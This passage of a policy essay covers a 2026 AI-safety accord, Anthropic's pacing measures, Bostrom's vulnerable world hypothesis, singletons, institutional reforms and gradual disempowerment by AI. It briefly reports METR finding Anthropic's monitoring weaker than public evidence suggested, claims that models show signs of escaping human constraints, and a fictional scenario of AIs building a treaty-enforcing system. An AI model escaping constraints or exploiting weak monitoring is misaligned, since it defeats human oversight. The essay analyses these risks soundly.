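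On 29 September, less than three weeks after the essay, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

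The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

| Commitment | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models | December 2026 |
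| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying | January 2027 |

These commitments are easy to check, unlike a general promise to be careful. But a company could meet all of them without slowing down. They are also voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline.

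Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators who cannot punish anyone may still be useful if they can publish what they find, since a bad report could alarm customers and legislators. Their usefulness would then depend on what a company shows them and lets them publish.

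The clearest evidence so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. On 20 October it published a review of the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

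### Has anyone slowed down?

In the second essay, Amodei outlined a possible law and listed steps that Anthropic was already taking. The most novel step is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, but can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls this an experiment and recommends that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

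Anthropic also delayed the initial training (pretraining) of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay. The company has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving over 100 more. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate what the delays would achieve. The table gives his median estimates, which he considers very uncertain, and the status of each measure in early December.

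| Measure | State in early December | Delay before AI can do all AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait at Anthropic | Adopted as an experiment | About 2 weeks, if it continues throughout |
| Later start to pretraining | Under way | 2 to 3 days before AI reaches dangerous capabilities |
| 60- to 90-day wait required by law | Proposed | About 2 months |
| Evaluators and auditors | Evaluators at work in Anthropic, auditors due by 31 December | No direct effect |
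| Common limit on pace | Proposed | None yet |

A six-week delay gains only a few days because the company's researchers keep working during it. The estimate for the legal waiting period is generous because it is based on a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would also limit the computing power companies may use for AI research.

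Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much less polite about the 14-day wait. He had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, he thought he should have said 85, not 50. He supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, would follow once self-improvement took off. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks.

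Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. The pause protects the public from some dangers, but it doesn't by itself slow research inside the company. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it.

The models released since September show no obvious slowdown. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which in the company's tests matched or beat human professionals on 41.3 per cent of a set of real freelance projects. The company reported about 21 per cent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Developers had probably begun work on these models before Amodei's first essay, so the releases aren't evidence that anyone broke a promise. If the industry does slow down, the effect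 should appear in models released in 2027.

### What China has said

Beijing did not take up Amodei's proposal in September, according to Parekh. But the White House took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

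That month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

These statements weaken the claim that Chinese leaders would never take the danger seriously. They don't show that China would accept a limit on its own developers, especially while it is behind and the United States is restricting its access to chips. American officials, too, could call AI an existential danger and still try to win the race.

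An agreement would also be hard to verify. Satellites helped the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missiles, but they cannot show whether a company has used a new model in its research during a waiting period. Chinese and American evaluators might have to work inside the other country's leading companies, which neither government is likely to accept soon. A hotline is a modest start, but it could give the two governments some practice in sharing bad news.

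### Sincere, self-interested or both?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has a reason to want everyone to slow down at once, because it would stay ahead. Tighter export controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Karpf adds that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay the public offering.

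Self-interest explains some of the other facts less well. Altman and Musk also supported the idea, though companies that are behind have less to gain from a slowdown that keeps developers in their current order. Their support is only weak evidence of other motives, because they did not commit to a particular limit. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence, because Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that cared only about its lead would be unlikely to risk six weeks of it unless it expected to gain more from good publicity or better security.

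The gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone is consistent with a company caught in a collective action problem, but also with one that wants credit for caution while giving up little. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger who criticised Anthropic's draft bill, makes a related objection to the company's whole strategy. Anthropic tries to stay near the front so that other developers will copy its safety practices, but this also pushes them to go faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

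Amodei's proposals for a law are some evidence that he is sincere, because they are stricter than the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October. In the second essay, he wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He would also let the government block a model's training or internal use, as well as its release, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Such a law could cost Anthropic a great deal. But criticism of the draft may have influenced the change, and supporting a strict law carries little risk until Congress is close to passing one.

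Sincerity and self-interest can also coincide. DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly because it expected to profit from the substitutes, and the treaty still protected the ozone layer. Amodei's motives would matter less if a law set the length of the wait and an independent body enforced it. For now, Anthropic decides how long to wait. It has said it will extend the delay to its next model if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January. That choice would be much harder if a rival had overtaken Anthropic by then.

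## What would make humanity act more like one agent, and at what cost?

A world authority could order every AI developer to wait, so none would have to fear that a rival would overtake it in the meantime. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) argues that humanity may need authorities of roughly that strength to survive its own inventions. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one by luck, and they can't uninvent a technology once they have it.

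His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that over 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
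- People and states have many different motives. Most pursue ordinary interests such as money and status, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He includes losses short of extinction because he thinks they would be bad enough to justify drastic political change.

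### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have reason to use a devastating technology | A nuclear power can destroy its rival safely by striking first |
| 2b | A great many people gain from actions that each do slight harm | Greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20°C, not about 3°C |
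| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users overlook | A physics experiment turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter |

Whether a weapon creates a type 1 vulnerability depends on both how destructive it is and how easy it is to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same team could make a virus that killed billions from a single release.

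In his type 2a example, a nuclear war could start without fanatics. During the Cold War, each superpower had missile submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack. If a new technology had made the submarines easy to find, each side would have had reason to fire first, if only because it expected the other to do so.

Better coordination would not help in a pure type 0 case, because everyone involved agrees to go ahead and everyone is wrong, so a united humanity would make the same mistake. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. If a similar error had concealed a real danger of igniting the atmosphere, the first nuclear test in 1945 would have killed everyone.

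### From black balls to world government

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: stopping technological development, changing what people want, policing individuals far more effectively, and governing states far more effectively. He rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic and as a catastrophe in itself. The second objection depends on the contested view that permanent stagnation would ruin humanity's future.

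Changing people's motives would do little to reduce type 1 dangers. If one person in a million would use an easily made weapon, there are about 8,000 potential attackers. Nobody knows how many attacks would devastate civilisation. Suppose the number lies between 1 and 10,000, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 1 to 10 is as likely as 1,000 to 10,000. Then 8,000 attackers would be enough in about 98 per cent of cases, and half that number would still be enough in 90 per cent. Bostrom similarly expects that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

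That leaves policing, which would have to be extraordinarily good. If each of the 8,000 could destroy a city, a police force that stopped 99 per cent of them would still leave 80 cities destroyed. If any one of them could kill everyone, a 90 per cent chance of survival would require each attacker's chance of getting past the police to be no more than about one in 76,000.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what this might involve. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

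The number of false alarms might matter more than the price. Bostrom thinks that after attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters among eight billion people, that ratio would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. The system could wrongly accuse no more than one person in 10,000 to stay within that number. If it wrongly accused one in a hundred, 80 million innocent people would go to prison.

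Policing within each country would not be enough, because one state that refused to watch its citizens could endanger all the others. It also would not stop governments from striking first or leaving others to cut emissions. For those cases, Bostrom wants a global body that can make states cooperate even when their security is at stake. It might order the destruction of all nuclear weapons and send in inspectors, or keep its own arsenal to deter anyone from rebuilding one.

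Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears, because a laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He also does not expect governments to agree quickly once they see a danger, since decades of fear did not persuade them to abolish nuclear weapons. One possibility is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", which designers could reduce by requiring several independent bodies to approve each use.

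Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He says his argument gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, that other reasons might outweigh it, and that he has said almost nothing about the dangers of such measures because they are already well known. Critics sometimes miss these qualifications. A reader of the online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complained that it treated measures Bostrom analyses as measures he advocates. Bostrom suggests starting with partial protections, such as closer monitoring of biological laboratories.

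Bostrom's hypothesis is a reason to want an authority that can prevent catastrophe, but it does not require that authority to be legitimate or fair, which should worry even people who accept the argument. He points out that one dominant superpower could in theory provide the necessary protection by imposing it on everyone else.

### One decision-maker and no way out

A singleton could provide both the policing and the global governance. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order whose highest decision-making body can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a moral code that everyone followed and enforced, if the code coordinated the whole world's behaviour. A singleton could leave people free to pursue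 very different aims, as a liberal state does.

All singletons can solve global coordination problems, but they may use that ability for terrible ends. The danger is greater than with an ordinary state, because other countries limit the damage a bad government can do. They may overtake it economically, take in its refugees, intervene, or show its people that life can be better. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to do any of this, and lobbyists would have to capture only one regulator.

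Some invented figures show how much the loss of neighbours could matter. If a country has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 5 per cent chance each year of falling, it will spend about a sixth of its time under tyranny in the long run. A singleton that faced the same 1 per cent risk, but could crush every revolt, would have a 63 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny within a century.

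Ord defines existential catastrophe to include permanent global tyranny, so a singleton lowers existential risk only if the risk it removes is greater than the risk that it becomes such a tyranny. If it prevented disasters that had a 0.2 per cent chance of occurring each year, its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would have to stay below about 0.2 per cent a year. Nobody can estimate either probability well. Bostrom adds that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might even lower the risk of tyranny, by preventing a worse project begun in a crisis.

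Under a world government, the world would also lose some of its ability to learn from experiments. A world government that tries one new policy might have a 30 per cent chance of success. If ten countries each try a different policy with the same independent chance, at least one succeeds 97 per cent of the time, and the others can copy it. The same arithmetic underlies the unilateralist's curse, in which one country that acts differently brings disaster on all. Variety is therefore valuable in pension schemes, whose failures mostly harm the country that tries them, but dangerous in research on deadly viruses. A wise singleton could allow variety in pensions and restrict it in virus research, but its subjects would depend on it to keep making such choices wisely.

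### Are extreme scenarios a good guide?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018) is more sceptical of the whole approach. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance should also look for unfamiliar harms. He worries that "bad cases make bad law", because it is very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that would justify more government against unlikely ones that would justify less.

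Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, because he has seen no data showing this. He quotes Sandberg, who compared weapons on a lethality index and found that nuclear bombs and AK-47 rifles scored about the same per dollar. Sandberg saw no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

This is useful evidence about ordinary weapons, but a single discovery could break the trend. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once someone understood the chemistry, they could set the whole surface alight with a spark and a little oxygen, and nothing in the planet's history would have warned them. Nielsen, a physicist by training,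 has checked the chemistry only roughly, but his example shows why a good safety record gives limited reassurance about what scientists may find next.

Bostrom's argument does not show how likely a black ball is. He says the case for stronger powers is roughly as strong as the probability that his hypothesis is true. Anyone who thinks that probability is tiny can therefore reasonably reject a worldwide surveillance system, even if they accept every other step of the argument.

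### Steering technology instead of policing people

People could try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that defences arrive before the weapons they protect against. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because it could make bombs easier to build, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. The order of discovery matters even if people eventually invent everything. But he doubts that this approach can protect a world in which attack is permanently easier than defence.

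*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* is more hopeful, and argues that excellent vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could deal with an engineered virus without mass surveillance. Whether these defences arrive in time depends partly on who pays for them. Nielsen points out that markets provide too little safety because it is largely a public good, so a society that leaves research to the market will favour whatever sells. He wants institutions that make protective work profitable while preserving a liberal society.

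In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies to find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He compares the map to a car mechanic's knowledge of which parts tend to fail. The comparison is only partly convincing, because mechanics learn from cars that have already broken down, while the map would have to cover technologies that do not exist yet. A good map could also help an attacker find dangerous technologies.

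His other proposal is to resist totalitarianism, because he thinks it produces people who want to destroy the world. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. If he is right, an oppressive surveillance system would create some of the people it was meant to catch. But a novel is weak evidence for this, and by the calculation above, even doubling the number of such people might change the risk only modestly.

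Nielsen asks whether people could design a surveillance system that detects catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least as much liberty and privacy as they have now. He is somewhat encouraged that Apple and Google know far more about most people than the Stasi did but seem to have done them much less harm. That comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because the companies cannot imprison people as the Stasi could. He argues more convincingly that secret police forces rarely had outside oversight, so designers have hardly tried many of the obvious safeguards.

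### Remedies for particular failures

More limited reforms would not protect against every black ball, but each could correct a known weakness without creating a ruler of the world.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties with inspection | Each rival fears that the others will cheat | States can refuse to join, or leave |
| Overlapping institutions without a centre | One authority makes a mistake or serves a special interest | A determined state can bypass them |
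| Strict liability and compulsory insurance | Firms keep the gains while others bear the risk | Nobody can pay for the largest losses |
| Citizens' assemblies | Elections reward quick results and party loyalty | Governments can ignore their advice |
| Bodies that represent future generations | People not yet born have no vote | The next government can abolish them |

The more a state could gain by cheating, the more likely inspectors must be to catch it. If a state would gain $10 billion by cheating undetected but lose $40 billion to sanctions if caught, cheating loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 20 per cent. For a secret weapon worth $1 trillion, the same sanctions would deter cheating only if that chance exceeded 96 per cent. Inspection therefore works best on weapons that are hard to hide or bring only a modest advantage.

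Bostrom's partial protections against biological attacks form a system of overlapping institutions, much like the one Ostrom recommended for the climate. A funder could refuse to pay for a dangerous experiment, an ethics committee could reject it, a laboratory could vet its staff, and a company that makes DNA could screen its customers. If each independently stopped 80 per cent of dangerous projects, only about one in 600 would get past all four. Many more would get through if all four relied on the same incomplete list of dangerous viruses. An attacker could also look for a country with laxer rules.

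Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. It would not deter the firm that risked a $10 trillion disaster but could lose only $100 billion. Compulsory insurance for the full amount would in effect charge the firm in advance for the expected harm. It would also reward caution, because a safety measure that halved the 1 per cent risk would halve the $100 billion premium.

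But no insurer could pay $10 trillion. If the law required cover for only $500 billion, the premium would fall to about $5 billion, and the firm would launch. The nuclear industry already has this problem. American law makes owners of nuclear power stations buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after an accident. Together, these provide roughly $16 billion. The Japanese government estimates that the Fukushima disaster cost roughly ten times as much.

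Nielsen suggests that governments might tax dangerous AI, much as they tax carbon. Unlike insurance, a tax could deter a firm even if nobody could afford to compensate the victims. But the right rate would be hard to find, especially for AI models that also benefit the public.

Better incentives for firms would not make governments less short-sighted. In Cargill and John's collection, John and MacAskill propose permanent "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve for about two years and advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would not need donors or votes, and random selection would make an assembly fairly representative. If 60 per cent of the public favoured caution, an assembly of 100 would have about a 97 per cent chance of starting with a cautious majority. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which began in 2016, led to a referendum that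 removed the constitutional ban on abortion. This is good evidence that such bodies can settle a divisive question for people alive now, but much weaker evidence that they would make sacrifices for people in 2200.

John and MacAskill would also require governments to publish the long-term effects of major laws and to consult independent research institutes. The US Congress had such an institute, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995. It produced about 750 studies, and according to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion, but Congress still closed it. Israel and Hungary each created a commissioner for future generations and ended the arrangement within about five years.

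John and MacAskill's most ambitious proposal is a second legislative chamber whose only task is to protect future people. Every law would need its consent. Decades later, a future chamber would set the members' pensions according to how well their decisions had turned out, which would give them a reason to look ahead. Members of that future chamber would know that a still later one would judge them in turn, so the incentive could extend beyond any one lifetime. The scheme would fail if later members cared only about their own time, and John and MacAskill call it speculative.

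Wales has gone further than most countries in requiring government to plan for the long term. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to set and pursue long-term goals, and it created a commissioner to monitor them. The Act's effects are hard to separate from other influences. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a £1.4 billion motorway that the commissioner had opposed, but the first minister cited its cost as well as the environmental damage. The commissioner also has no power over nuclear arsenals or American AI companies.

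### Could AI help people coordinate?

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) suggests that AI systems might make more credible commitments than people can, which could help rivals avoid wars and arms races. AI might also help people check evidence and notice the limits of their own views. Such help may become urgent, since 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* warns that if AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, people may have only months to make decisions that once took years.

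An online essay, *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, makes the most optimistic case. It argues that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people destroy it, it will be because they coordinated badly, steered their institutions badly or misunderstood what was happening. If AI tools improved all three enough, it says, people could remove most human-made existential risk, perhaps permanently.

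The premise is true, but it supports only part of the conclusion. The owners of the firm with limited liability don't want a disaster either, but they still gain on average by risking one. Better forecasts would only give them more evidence that the launch was good for them, and better coordination might help their industry lobby against restrictions. AI tools would help more among rivals who all want to stop, provided each could trust the system that checked the others.

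It is also unclear whose aims a system that coordinated everyone should serve. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) proposes aligning any AI that affects all of humanity with "the will of humanity", but concedes that this phrase seems to treat humanity's will as a single thing. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) objects that humanity has no coherent objective for an AI to adopt. In the example of the three blocs that disagreed about racing or pausing, even if an AI knew everyone's preferences perfectly, two blocs would still prefer some alternative to whatever it chose. The AI could help them find a compromise that nobody had considered. If the blocs still disagreed, its designers would have decided whose preferences prevailed.

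### Could AI make people easier to ignore?

In a 2025 paper, the AI researchers Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described a more pessimistic possibility, which they call gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does more of this work, institutions can prosper while neglecting people. Voting and consumer choice may then have less influence too, because governments depend less on public cooperation and people earn less to spend.

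AI could weaken people's leverage over their government by making strikes less disruptive. If human labour produces 80 per cent of a country's output, a strike by half the workforce stops about 40 per cent of production. If human labour produces 5 per cent, the same strike stops 2.5 per cent, and a government could ignore it. This can happen without a tyrant planning it, because companies replace staff with cheaper AI to keep up with competitors, and a country that forbids the change may fall behind its rivals. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* contrasts a coup, in which someone seizes the power to steer society, with this process, in which people lose that power without anyone taking it.

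*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a favourable review of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, acknowledges that it has no good solution. But the argument may understate how well institutions can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Rich democracies pay pensions to millions of retired people, who can still vote and often do. The comparison is imperfect because the workers who support pensioners expect to retire one day, whereas a government that depended on AI would have no such group to satisfy. Still, it suggests that legal rights can outlast economic usefulness, at least as long as elections decide who governs.

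A reader of *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* objects that coordination might be easy once AI reliably does what its makers want, citing AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which American and Chinese AIs design a new system, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce a treaty between their countries. Such a system might stop competition from pushing both countries to hand over more and more control. It would also be close to a singleton, so people would need to decide what it would enforce before they switched it on. Two governments that no longer depended on their citizens could write a treaty that kept the peace between the two countries but gave their citizens no say.
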